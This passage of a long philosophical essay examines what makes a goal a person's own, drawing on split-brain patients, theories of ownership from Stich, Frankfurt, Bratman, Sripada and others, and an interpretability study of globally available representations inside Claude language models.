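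*Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's abstracts for a March 2026 symposium, includes both sides of the continuing dispute. De Haan, who worked with Pinto, restates the case for one agent. Miller reports that some recently operated patients showed no sign of unified control when they did a version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. The abstract gives no scores, so it is hard to say how strongly this counts against Pinto's result. The two groups of patients also differ in how long ago they had surgery, which could explain why they behave differently.

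These experiments tested what patients could report seeing, not what they wanted, but they are relevant to the case of the man who walked. If a patient can say aloud what appeared on his left, he could presumably also say that he walked because of an instruction on the screen, and his goal would then be accessible in the ordinary way. Goals that a patient can't report would be common only if the textbook account is right, or only among the patients it fits.

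### What one centimetre of fibres preserved

Miller, the neurologist Lukas Volz and their colleagues have studied a group of German patients who had the operation as adults. One of them, BT, kept about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. Fernandez reports that BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

Researchers had long thought that each part of the corpus callosum connects particular regions and carries particular kinds of information. The splenium mostly connects visual areas, so BT's hemispheres should have been able to share what he saw but not what he felt with his hands. Bekir and colleagues compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery.

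| Task | BT | TJ | NR | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers the experimenter held up on the right | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | Not tested |
| Say how many fingers the experimenter held up on the left | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | Not tested |
| Show on the same hand where the experimenter touched it | 10 of 10 | 26 of 26 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Show the matching place on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
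| Name an object held in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

BT had no apparent difficulty with any of this. The other patients did well when one hemisphere could do the whole task, but much worse when that hemisphere needed information from the other. TJ's results for touch are the clearest. She said she could feel nothing in her left hand, yet when the experimenter touched it, she used that hand to show exactly where.

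Several of the other scores come from very few trials. NR named three of five objects correctly, which Bekir and colleagues count as a failure because someone guessing among the five would do that well about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. But a blindfolded patient who doesn't know which five objects are coming would rarely guess even one. NR may therefore have had some information about what was in his left hand, and the division may have been incomplete even in him.

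Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned six patients at rest and compared their brain activity with that of 100 healthy adults. Four patients had complete cuts of the corpus callosum and two had partial ones: BT and a patient who had kept about 62% of it. Petrova (2025) reports these figures in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. In healthy people, activity in the two hemispheres rises and falls together. This coordination had largely broken down in the four patients with complete cuts, but looked almost normal in the two with partial cuts.

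The hemispheres can be synchronised without exchanging information. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, a conference poster, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) compared eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched films for 15 minutes. The hemispheres became more synchronised during the films, presumably because both were receiving the same sights and sounds. For BT, though, both the synchrony at rest and the bedside tests suggest that the hemispheres are exchanging information.

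It isn't clear whether BT's hemispheres stayed connected or reconnected later, because Bekir and colleagues first tested him almost six years after his operation. Earlier patients with a similar remnant showed some signs of disconnection when researchers tested them within six months, which suggests that the brain needs time to reroute information. In either case, the size of the cut is a poor guide to what information one hemisphere can use from the other. Nobody gave BT a test like the one with P.S.'s two jobs. But if every kind of information the researchers tested can cross that centimetre, his goals probably can too.

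### How many minds?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a complete cut leaves one conscious subject or two. De Haan and colleagues concluded that the evidence can't yet settle this. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had already concluded in 1971 that the problem might lie in the question. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes him as tracing the difficulty to the idea of "a single person, a single subject of experience and action". He doubted that such a patient has any whole number of minds.

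On the two-subject view, each hemisphere supports its own stream of consciousness. This fits the "TAXABLE" trial and Miller's results, and it would allow P.S. to have two sets of goals, each available to a different subject. The main difficulty for this view is that, in everyday life, patients say they feel unchanged and their families encounter only one person. If a second subject had lived in the right hemisphere for years, unable to speak, we might expect it to have shown some sign of frustration.

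Defenders of the view can answer that the two subjects rarely have anything to disagree about. They share a body, hear the same conversations and, once the eyes move, see the same things. They also share a past. TJ had her operation at 49, so each hemisphere presumably kept much of what she had learned and cared about.

On Pinto's view, a split-brain patient is one subject with divided perception, and so presumably has one set of goals. This easily explains patients' everyday lives, but it has more trouble with TJ, who could perfectly locate touches on one hand while insisting that she felt nothing there. The partial-unity view falls between Pinto's view and the view that the patient has two separate streams of experience. It holds that experiences in the two hemispheres may not belong together, even though each belongs together with a third experience, such as a feeling of fear. Many philosophers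 find this hard to imagine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two separate streams are just as hard to imagine from a single point of view.

The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks that a split-brain patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres, depending on which one wins the competition for attention. This could explain the man who walked. On this view, his goal was conscious while the stream was in his right hemisphere, but he needed the left hemisphere to answer a question aloud, and the goal did not move there with the stream. Bayne accepts that patients' failure to notice any conflict is the most serious problem for his view. The philosopher Christopher Hill adds that concentrating on one place mostly takes attention away from nearby places on the same side, so the two hemispheres may not compete in the way Bayne's view requires.

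Elizabeth Schechter, also a philosopher, argues that a split-brain patient usually has two minds but is still one person. We count people partly by who made a promise, who is married to whom and who should get the bill, and in all these ways a split-brain patient counts as one. de Haan and colleagues also report that a patient can recognise his own face in a photograph equally well with either hemisphere, so neither mind, if there are two, seems to think it is somebody else.

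Schechter returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, "Action unity of consciousness". According to the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025), she notes that one of the two kinds of divided behaviour that first suggested two streams of consciousness tends to become rarer and milder over time. Some neuroscientists argue that information about movement still passes between the hemispheres, so consciousness is unified. She replies that such unity would be quite unlike what philosophers usually mean by the unity of consciousness. She proposes a new relation that might survive the operation, and asks whether it is a form of conscious unity.

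Her distinction is useful for goals because two minds could guide one body smoothly without either having access to the other's aims. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs coordinate closely, although one may plan to sell it and the other to keep it. So even if Pinto is right that patients control their actions in a unified way, it doesn't follow that every goal is available to the whole patient.

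de Haan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would test for separate decisions. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining something, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the choices were unrelated, they would match about a quarter of the time, which would count strongly against a single agent. A high rate of matches would be harder to interpret. Two hemispheres with the same past might both prefer the same option, just as twins might both order the chocolate ice cream.

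### Available to which system?

In a healthy brain, we don't need to say which mind a goal is globally available in, because there is only one candidate. After the corpus callosum is completely cut, there are at least two. According to *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, each hemisphere keeps its own connections to the senses and muscles after a callosotomy. De Haan and colleagues add that each has its own prefrontal hub, from which it could broadcast information. On workspace theory, a goal could then be available throughout the right hemisphere and nowhere in the left. Whether it counts as globally available depends on whether we mean available to the right hemisphere or to the whole brain.

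Suppose the man who walked did have the goal of walking and had agreed to follow the instructions on the screen.

| Whose goal is it? | Where must it be available? | Is it available there? | Does it refute the claim that one's own goals must be globally available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole person's | Across both hemispheres | No | Yes |
| The whole person's | Within either hemisphere | Yes, if the right hemisphere can use it widely enough | No |
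| The right hemisphere's | Within the right hemisphere | Yes, on the same condition | No |

A goal in a split-brain patient's right hemisphere may only guide the left hand, without entering into reasoning and planning. Bekir and colleagues asked TJ to make simple gestures with her left hand, such as a fist or a thumbs-up. She managed only 4 of 12 when they told her what to do, but all 9 when she could copy them. Her right hemisphere may therefore understand little speech, and a goal confined to it might be available for only a narrow range of uses. P.S.'s right hemisphere could do far more, so we would have to check each patient separately.

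It seems natural to require that a goal be available to whatever owns it, so a goal owned by the whole person should be available to the whole person. But this can't require her to use the goal with every part of her brain at once, because no one ever does that. Block did not require speech for access, so if the patient can use his right hemisphere to reason about walking and choose a route, one could say that he has access to the goal but can't talk about it.

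Asking a direct question has the same ambiguity. When the experimenters asked the man where he was going, he said aloud that he was getting a Coke. If they had given him cards reading "walk" and "get a drink" and asked him to point with his left hand, he might have chosen "walk". The goal would then be accessible through one way of answering but not the other, and neither way is obviously the right one. The chicken-and-shovel experiment shows that speech can be badly misleading in these patients, even though we tend to trust it because it is how people normally tell us what they want.

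Levy's argument, which requires contact with the full range of a person's beliefs and values, gives no reason to favour the speaking hemisphere either. If that range is spread across both hemispheres, neither of P.S.'s wishes was his own, because the beliefs and values in his left hemisphere had not influenced his wish to race cars, and those in his right had not influenced his wish to be a draughtsman. If each hemisphere instead has its own full range, both wishes meet the requirement, but they belong to two different owners. Either way, the argument gives no reason to count the job he named aloud as what he really wanted and the other as a malfunction.

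Few of a patient's goals raise this problem, however. A woman who went into the operation wanting to see her children grow up presumably has that goal in both hemispheres afterwards. She has one set of goals if we count by what she wants, and two if we count each hemisphere's copy separately. Asked about her children, she will give much the same answer whether she speaks or points with her left hand, so the goal is available on any of these definitions.

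The two hemispheres' copies of a goal could come to differ if one hemisphere learned something that the other didn't. Outcome devaluation could test this. An experimenter could teach a patient to earn crisps by pressing a key with either hand, and then show a picture of mould on the crisps to the right hemisphere only. If he stopped pressing with his left hand but carried on with his right, two copies of the goal would be guiding him, and only one would have changed. If he stopped with both, we would need to find out whether the left hemisphere had received the information about the mould or only a feeling of disgust, which could travel through the connections below the cortex that the surgery left intact.

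## Which condition of ownership fits all the cases?

If P.S. had a different goal in each hemisphere, it is hard to say whether either was his own. Global availability can't settle this, because a goal available to only one hemisphere isn't clearly available to him. Philosophers have proposed several other conditions that might do better. Most of these philosophers were writing about beliefs, desires or moral responsibility, so we have to adapt their conditions to goals.

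### Six conditions

The weak claim is that a goal must be accessible to be a person's own. We can also ask whether accessibility is sufficient, so that a goal is a person's own whenever attention or a direct question would bring it to mind.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described a different condition, integration. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why. Their brains must store some information about grammar, but we don't usually say that they believe the rules. Stich called such states subdoxastic. Unlike beliefs, they can't be reported or brought to consciousness, and they are largely isolated from the rest of what a person thinks. Suppose a linguist believes a certain grammatical rule and learns that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken. She will infer that Chomsky is mistaken. An ordinary speaker who learned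 the same thing wouldn't draw that conclusion, even if her brain stored the rule and used it whenever she spoke. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other.

By analogy, a goal is integrated if almost anything the person believes could affect whether or how she pursues it, and if she can weigh it against almost anything else she wants. In *Against Unconscious Volition*, Bayne (2024) gives the example of a man who has resolved to avoid sugar but finds himself reaching for a doughnut at an office party. He will stop if someone tells him that the doughnut is poisoned, that he'll get a million dollars for resisting it, or that better doughnuts are on the way. As far as Bayne knows, none of this would stop an anarchic hand.

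The endorsement condition comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In a 1971 article, which course notes from Pomona College quote at length, he defined a second-order volition as a desire for a particular desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients does not have a second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug. On this condition, a goal is a person's own only if she wants her desire for it to move her. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his desire for the drug not to move him, and can say that "a force other than his own" makes him take it.

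The philosopher Michael Bratman emphasises planning. His paper *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) describes how people form plans and policies that organise what they do over time. According to his *Rational Planning Agency*, plans should be consistent, include the means to their ends and stay fairly stable. So a goal might be a person's own if it has a place among plans that she keeps to these standards. According to a review of his essays *Structures of Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people can also have policies about their own deliberation. For example, a smoker might decide never to treat a craving as a reason to buy cigarettes.

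Other philosophers appeal to what a person cares about. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) proposed that an action expresses a person to the extent that the motives behind it are deep and don't conflict with her other deep motives. *Self-expression* (Sripada, 2015) gives a more exact account of caring. Someone who cares about a thing wants it for its own sake, wants to go on caring about it, tends to judge it good, and has emotions that depend on how it fares. An action expresses her if something she cares about motivated it. The care must do more than help cause the action, since a father who gets a headache from worrying about his missing son does not express his love by taking an aspirin. For a goal to be a person's own, something she cares about must motivate her to pursue it.

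Finally, Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland argued in 2009 that people can control their actions without doing so consciously. They restated this view in the National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010), which discusses some researchers' view that situations affect people's behaviour much more than we suppose, and so reduce their responsibility more often. Suhler and Churchland think that someone is in control, even when influenced in ways she doesn't notice, if she can stick to a goal despite distractions, suppress unsuitable impulses and stop when circumstances change. On this condition, a goal is her own if she pursues it with such control.

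The table shows whether each goal is the person's own under each condition. Some of the answers are guesses, because researchers have not tested most of these conditions on most of the cases. The table assumes that the primed goal, the picture-hanger's goal, the anarchic hand's goal and the right hemisphere's goal exist.

| Goal | Accessibility | Integration | Endorsement | Planning | Care | Control |
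|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primed goal: to do well at a word puzzle | Yes | Yes | Often no | Perhaps | Yes, if she cares about doing well | Yes |
| Strict habit: putting sugar in coffee | No goal | No goal | No goal | No goal | No goal | No goal |
| Everyday habit: to drive home | Yes | Yes | Often no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skill: to keep an opponent at the back of the court | Yes | Yes | Often no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
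| Skill: to hold the racket at a certain angle | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Utilization behaviour: to hang a picture | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anarchic hand: to take food out of a trolley | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Non-speaking hemisphere: to walk when told to | Depends how we ask | Depends whose beliefs count | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps |

### Is it enough to be able to name a goal?

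The man who hung a picture in the supposed museum could probably have named his goal. But patients like him may carry on even when the doctor tells them to stop, which suggests that being accessible isn't enough to make a goal a person's own.

An argument by the philosopher Declan Smithies could help someone who disagrees. In a blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he imagines a person who judges that a grammatical rule is correct whenever she considers it. She also believes that if the rule is correct, Chomsky is mistaken, but she isn't disposed to draw that conclusion. Smithies thinks this would be irrational. It could be irrational only if she believed the rule, so her state must be a belief, however isolated it is. Similarly, one could say that hanging the picture is the patient's own goal, and that he is irrational if he carries on when the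 doctor tells him to stop.

This description would fit someone who usually responds to reasons but has ignored one. It seems wrong for a patient whose goal almost nothing could change, because we call people irrational for ignoring reasons they were able to respond to, and brain damage may have removed that ability.

Another difficulty with relying on direct questions is that they can lead people to form new beliefs. Stich describes experiments in which E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, with her pupils enlarged in one. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, but Stich doesn't think they had believed all along that the pupils were larger. A question about the pupils would have given them a new belief, whereas asking someone for her mother's maiden name reminds her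 of something she already believed.

A question can create a goal in the same way. If a doctor asks a patient who is reaching for a glass whether he wants a drink, the patient may say yes because the question has given him the idea. To find out whether he already had the goal, we would need to know what was affecting his behaviour before the doctor asked. Stich similarly explains the difference between the two questions by saying that the maiden name was already connected with the person's other beliefs, whereas the information about the pupils was not. Even in ordinary cases, therefore, accessibility seems not to be enough without some integration.

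### Can a goal be integrated without being available?

Suppose a woman hasn't spoken to her sister for ten years. She turns down a good job in Leeds for a worse one in Bristol, where her sister lives. When her sister moves to Lisbon, the woman starts learning Portuguese and looking for work there. She has other explanations for all this, and when a friend asks whether she wants to be near her sister, she sincerely says no. If her explanations don't fit what she does, it seems natural to say that she wants to be near her sister without knowing it.

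Smithies argues that someone who draws conclusions from a grammatical rule, but isn't disposed to judge that the rule is correct, doesn't believe it. A similar argument about goals is less convincing, because if we told the woman that she was deceiving herself about what she wants, we would be assuming that she wants it.

Someone who thinks accessibility is necessary has a better reply, which Stich gives when he discusses psychoanalysis. He allows that a person may have an unconscious belief that she could report if some mechanism were not actively blocking it. The same exception could apply to the woman's goal. But the exception makes the weak claim much harder to test, because one could explain away any inaccessible goal by supposing that something was blocking it. Applying the exception would require separate evidence of the block, for instance that she changes the subject whenever anyone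 mentions her sister.

Whether the woman would be a counterexample also depends on what "available" means. Block doesn't require that a person be able to report a content for it to be available, so any fully integrated goal would seem to be available in his sense. Integration and availability would then be largely the same thing, and no integrated goal could be a counterexample. But the weak claim requires that the goal come to mind when the person is asked about it directly, so the woman would be a counterexample to that claim if she existed.

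Broadcasting is one mechanism for integrating a goal, and in principle a goal could be integrated without it. Imagine a brain with 1,000 specialised processes. Connecting every pair directly would take 499,500 links, while connecting each process to a shared store would take only 1,000. This suggests an answer to Stich's closing question of why integration and access to consciousness go together. If workspace theory is right, both depend on the same shared store, and a brain would need far more wiring to do without it. But a goal could still interact with some of a person's values through a few direct links, as King and Carruthers think happens when thoughts compete for attention.

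Bayne argues that a goal can't be integrated in the right way without consciousness. His argument is about volitions, by which he means representations that are starting and guiding an action now. It has three premises:

1. A volition belongs to the whole person, not to a part of her.
2. Whatever belongs to the whole person must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency", roughly the overall direction of what she does.
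3. Only conscious representations can contribute to this directly.

He concludes that there are no unconscious volitions. His argument doesn't apply to the plan to walk in the Alps next summer, since he accepts that a person can have an intention without being conscious of it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Bayne supports it with evidence from perception, where unconscious information can speed up or slow down a person's thinking but doesn't seem to make rational contact with her judgements and intentions. He then extends the idea to volition. One difficulty is that absent-minded actions can still respond to what a person knows. A man who is pacing while thinking about something else would stop if he noticed a venomous snake in the corner. Bayne answers that the man is faintly aware of pacing all along. That may be true, but the fact that he would stop isn't evidence for it, because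 he would also stop if he was unaware of his pacing but could have become aware of it at any moment.

In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness and Agency*, Hurley (1997) holds that a state can belong to a whole person or animal without being conscious, provided that its effects depend on what else the animal perceives and intends, and that it can be mistaken or inconsistent with the animal's other states. For example, a rat might prefer sex to food, food to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to sex. These preferences are inconsistent only if they all belong to the same rat. Hurley sees no obvious reason why this kind of agency should require consciousness, though she doesn't rule it out.

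### Endorsement and planning

The driver listening to the radio probably has no desire about her desire to get home. A small child who comforts a crying parent may not be able to form a desire about a desire, and Sripada also mentions a partly senile woman who enjoys helping to cook for her family. If endorsement were necessary for attributive ownership, none of them would have a goal of their own. The course notes also raise a regress problem. If the driver's desire to get home needs a second desire to make it hers, it is unclear why that second desire doesn't need a third.

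Frankfurt's best defence is that he was asking what makes someone a person and what it takes to have free will, not what it takes to have a desire. Besides the unwilling addict, he describes a "wanton" addict, who never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt doesn't doubt that this addict wants the drug. If the unwilling addict borrows money, lies to his family and crosses the city to get heroin, getting it is his goal in the attributive sense. When he speaks of a force that isn't his own, we can take him to mean that he doesn't endorse the goal.

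The planning condition is hard to apply to goals that people form on the spur of the moment. A man who suddenly decides to jump in a puddle may have no plan that includes doing so. Bratman can reply much as Frankfurt can, because he says that people are purposive agents but also "more than that". Planning helps explain how a person directs her life over months and years, but she can have a momentary purpose without it. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes the related point that philosophers who begin with fully intentional human action find it difficult to explain simpler kinds of agency.

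### Cares that people haven't noticed

Sripada says that people can be wrong about what they care about, and that a care can motivate someone without her knowing it. One of his examples is Yuko, who has just moved to the American Midwest. She happens to smile at a stranger, who beams back. Because she cares about other people's happiness, this makes her feel good, and she becomes more likely to smile at the next stranger. In one version, she doesn't know that she smiles at people, and would be surprised to see herself doing it on video. Sripada thinks her smiling still expresses who she is.

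If Yuko smiles in order to cheer people up, this could be the counterexample we need. She would readily say that she cares about other people's happiness, but she might sincerely deny that she was trying to cheer up the man who just walked past. However, the same learning could have produced a strict habit, in which seeing a face triggers a smile and no outcome guides it. Her smile would then express something she cares about but would not have a goal.

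Devaluation could distinguish the two. Suppose Yuko learns that people in her new town find it alarming when strangers smile at them. If she then smiles at them less, even though she never noticed that she smiled, some representation of how her smile affects people has probably been guiding her. If she keeps smiling as much as before, she probably has a strict habit.

In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller describes a hard case for Sripada's theory. He imagines a Huckleberry Finn who overcomes his sympathy for Jim and turns him in because his upbringing has taught him that he should. Nothing this Huck cares about supports what he does, so on Sripada's theory he isn't responsible for it, but Rudy-Hiller thinks he is clearly to blame. The case is at least as difficult for a care condition on goals. It would be strange to say that the goal isn't Huck's, since he decides to hand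 Jim over, looks for the slave hunters and could tell anyone what he is doing.

Sripada can reply that people often have conflicting cares, and that an action needs the support of only one of them. Perhaps this Huck cares about the approval of the people who brought him up. Rudy-Hiller objects that we can almost always find some such care. The unwilling addict presumably cares about pleasure, yet Sripada denies that taking the drug expresses him, on the grounds that the addict ranks his health and relationships far above that kind of pleasure. McConnell also criticizes the theory in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, because he thinks it holds people struggling to recover responsible for their relapses.

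These disputes are mostly about responsibility and what an action reveals about a person. Even if turning Jim in shows little of what this Huck cares about, we can still say it is his goal.

### Control by a person and control by her brain

Control is the only condition under which the angle of a tennis player's racket is clearly one of her own goals. Her brain adjusts the angle quickly and accurately without her noticing. But if unconscious control were enough, keeping her blood pressure within a certain range would also be one of her own goals.

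A defender of Suhler and Churchland can answer that they mean control by the person, and that a system inside a person can control something without her controlling it. *Consciousness and control* draws a similar distinction between the personal level and the level of systems. It also distinguishes conscious control from conscious access to control, and warns that researchers often confuse the two. The defender's answer is reasonable, but we then need a way to tell when the person is in control. The natural test is whether the process responds to a wide range of her beliefs and desires. The angle of the racket, like the grip on a cup, responds to these only through her larger aims. So we can use control to decide whose goal something is only if control includes integration.

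### Which disagreements remain?

If we keep attributive ownership separate from endorsement, responsibility and the sense of agency, most of these philosophers no longer contradict each other about the cases. The unwilling addict has a goal that he doesn't endorse. The driver has one that she has never reflected on, and the Huck who turns Jim in has one that doesn't express what he cares about. But there are still disputes about split-brain patients and about whether a goal can be a person's own if it responds to her beliefs but she can't name it, as with the woman and her sister.

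*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) suggests one way to describe these patients. It argues that someone whose beliefs and desires differ somewhat between contexts can reasonably attribute an attitude to "part of me" as well as to "me". For example, a lawyer may say that part of her wants to retire early, and P.S. might have said that part of him wanted to race cars. But the lawyer can compare retiring with everything else she wants before deciding. If the surgery prevented P.S. from comparing his two careers, "part of me" would describe a much deeper division in him than in her.

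Stich's exception for blocked beliefs gives some reason to say that the racing career was the whole person's goal, since P.S. could presumably have named it aloud if the surgeons had not cut the fibres. (The exception doesn't help with an anarchic hand, because without the brain damage the hand would probably not have been taking food out of the trolley.) Integration gives a reason to deny that the goal was the whole person's, if beliefs in only one hemisphere could affect it. Experiments could show how much information the hemispheres share, but we would still have to decide how much sharing is enough for a goal to belong to the whole person.

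### Does ownership come in degrees?

Integration fits all the cases. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states behind what people say meet tests such as integration only imperfectly, and that the states behind their other behaviour meet them better than we might expect. If ordinary beliefs are only partly integrated, it would be unreasonable to demand more integration from goals.

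A goal can be well connected with the rest of a person's mind and still fit badly with it. A smoker who has sworn to quit will walk to a different shop if the nearest one is closed, borrow money if necessary, and run home on hearing that the house is on fire. Almost anything the smoker learns could affect the search for cigarettes, even though the search conflicts with the resolution to quit. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is about fit. On their account, buying the cigarettes may express the smoker only to a limited degree, because it conflicts with other deep motives. Attributive ownership seems to depend on connection instead, and by that standard getting cigarettes is as much the smoker's goal as getting home is the driver's.

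There could still be borderline cases of attributive ownership. The man who hung the picture took account of being told he was in a museum. If he had carried on after his doctor told him to stop, his goal would have responded to some of what he heard but not all of it. We might say that the goal was partly his. Or we might say that a goal is a person's own once enough of her beliefs can change it, and that his was near that threshold. It is hard to see what evidence could decide between these descriptions, because both imply the same things about what would have stopped him.

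The weak claim could also be made a matter of degree, so that the harder it is for a person to bring a goal to mind, the less it is her own. This would fit an anarchic hand, whose goal the patient apparently can't bring to mind and has little reason to call hers. It would not fit the woman who follows her sister from city to city. She can't bring her goal to mind whatever she is asked, yet almost everything she learns about her sister changes what she does.

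## Which representations in language models are globally available?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are easier to examine than brains because researchers can record every number inside one, change a few of them and run the same text again. If a woman follows her sister from city to city but sincerely denies wanting to be near her, nobody can look for the goal in her brain this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied several versions of Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic, with these methods. They report that only a small part of what these models represent is available for reports, reasoning and many other uses.

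*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is about access consciousness and takes no position on whether the models experience anything. Anthropic published it in July 2026 alongside an external commentary, with responses from Dehaene, Naccache and five other researchers.

### How a language model passes information along

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token with a long list of numbers, called a vector, which at first encodes little more than which token it is. The vector passes through the model's layers in turn, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The model selects a token, adds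 it to the text and repeats the process.

The layers also use attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can't return to an earlier layer at the same token.

A model that completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" in steps has to identify the animal before it can give the number of legs. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model represents a spider at all, it must do so in the vectors between its layers, which a human reader sees only as lists of numbers.

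### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' method for reading these vectors, the Jacobian lens, measures what each one disposes the model to say, now or later. Suppose we raise one number in a middle layer by 0.01, and a number in the last layer rises by 0.03. The ratio between the two changes is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such ratios for every pair of numbers in the two layers. The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand passages of text and averaged them:

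J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the vector at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. E is the average over passages and over both token positions. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this table and then by the model's own unembedding matrix, W:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h ) )

The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, giving a ranked list of tokens. In the middle layers, the list for the prompt about webs includes "spider".

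The lens averages across passages because a pattern of numbers can make a word more likely in one passage for reasons specific to that passage. Suppose strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 2 in every passage, while strengthening another raises it by 2 in half the passages and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The two patterns have equally strong effects in any single passage, but their average effects are 2 and 0, and only the first is a general disposition to say "spider". The lens therefore picks out something close to what we have called accessible, meaning something the model could say if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to.

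In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out which patterns the lens's averaging gives the most weight. A pattern's weight is the product of three quantities: how large an effect it has on the last layer, how steady that effect is from one later token to the next, and how similar the effect is across contexts. They confirmed these tendencies in four models whose internals are public, but took no position on whether the patterns form a global workspace. Their result suggests that the lens could miss a goal that led to quite different words in different situations, because the goal would score low on the third quantity even if it had a powerful effect in each situation.

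Every token in the vocabulary has its own direction in the space of possible vectors. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a vector never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The method also lists single tokens without showing how they fit together, which limits what it can reveal about goals. A list containing "win" and "argument" would not show whether the model was trying to win the argument or had noticed that someone else was.

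### Flexible and automatic uses of the same information

A word on the list might only reflect something the model had worked out elsewhere. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the vector unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed a similar unstated step, 70% of swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the answer that fitted the new word.

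The researchers also checked whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the vector. Without using the lens, they found the model's overall pattern for an unstated step such as "China" and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The part inside made up 10 to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the part outside changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the J-space from changing in response.

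Other experiments compared tasks that depend on the same information. In one, the model read a short passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". In another, it read text with lines of similar length, and they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
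| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Say how many characters are in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, starting new lines at the right length | Line breaks in about the right place | The same line breaks |

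The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. These samples are small, but the language swap changed the answers to the direct and inferential questions on nearly every trial and had little effect on the other two tasks.

"Spanish" was in the J-space about equally often in all four language tasks, although it affected only two of them. Content can therefore be available throughout the system without guiding what the system is currently doing. In the other experiment, the character count was almost completely absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text. It appeared when the task was to report the count, and even more when the model needed the count to work out a first letter.

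Gurnee and colleagues compare the line breaks to blindsight, since in both cases information affects behaviour without being reported. But a patient with blindsight can't access the information when asked, whereas the model apparently can access the count, even though the count guided the line breaks without being accessed. The model is more like the lorry driver who slows down for a bend without thinking about it but could say that he was slowing down.

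In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers. Even in the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions, classified the sentiment of a text and found facts in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of a smaller Claude model. It did better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps in the J-space.

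In its summary for the public, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this as deleting the J-space "entirely". "Entirely" is too strong, because about 25 directions are typically active at once, and the researchers did not remove any word the model was about to say. The tasks the model could still do may make some use of the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that we could define an automatic task as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition, so no experiment could test it. They acknowledge that they chose tasks for which the distinction seemed clear beforehand, and that they can't yet predict which other tasks will need the J-space.

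### One change, many uses

Globally available content should be usable for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model incomplete sentences about France and replaced "France" with "China" in the same way each time. The model then named Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent.

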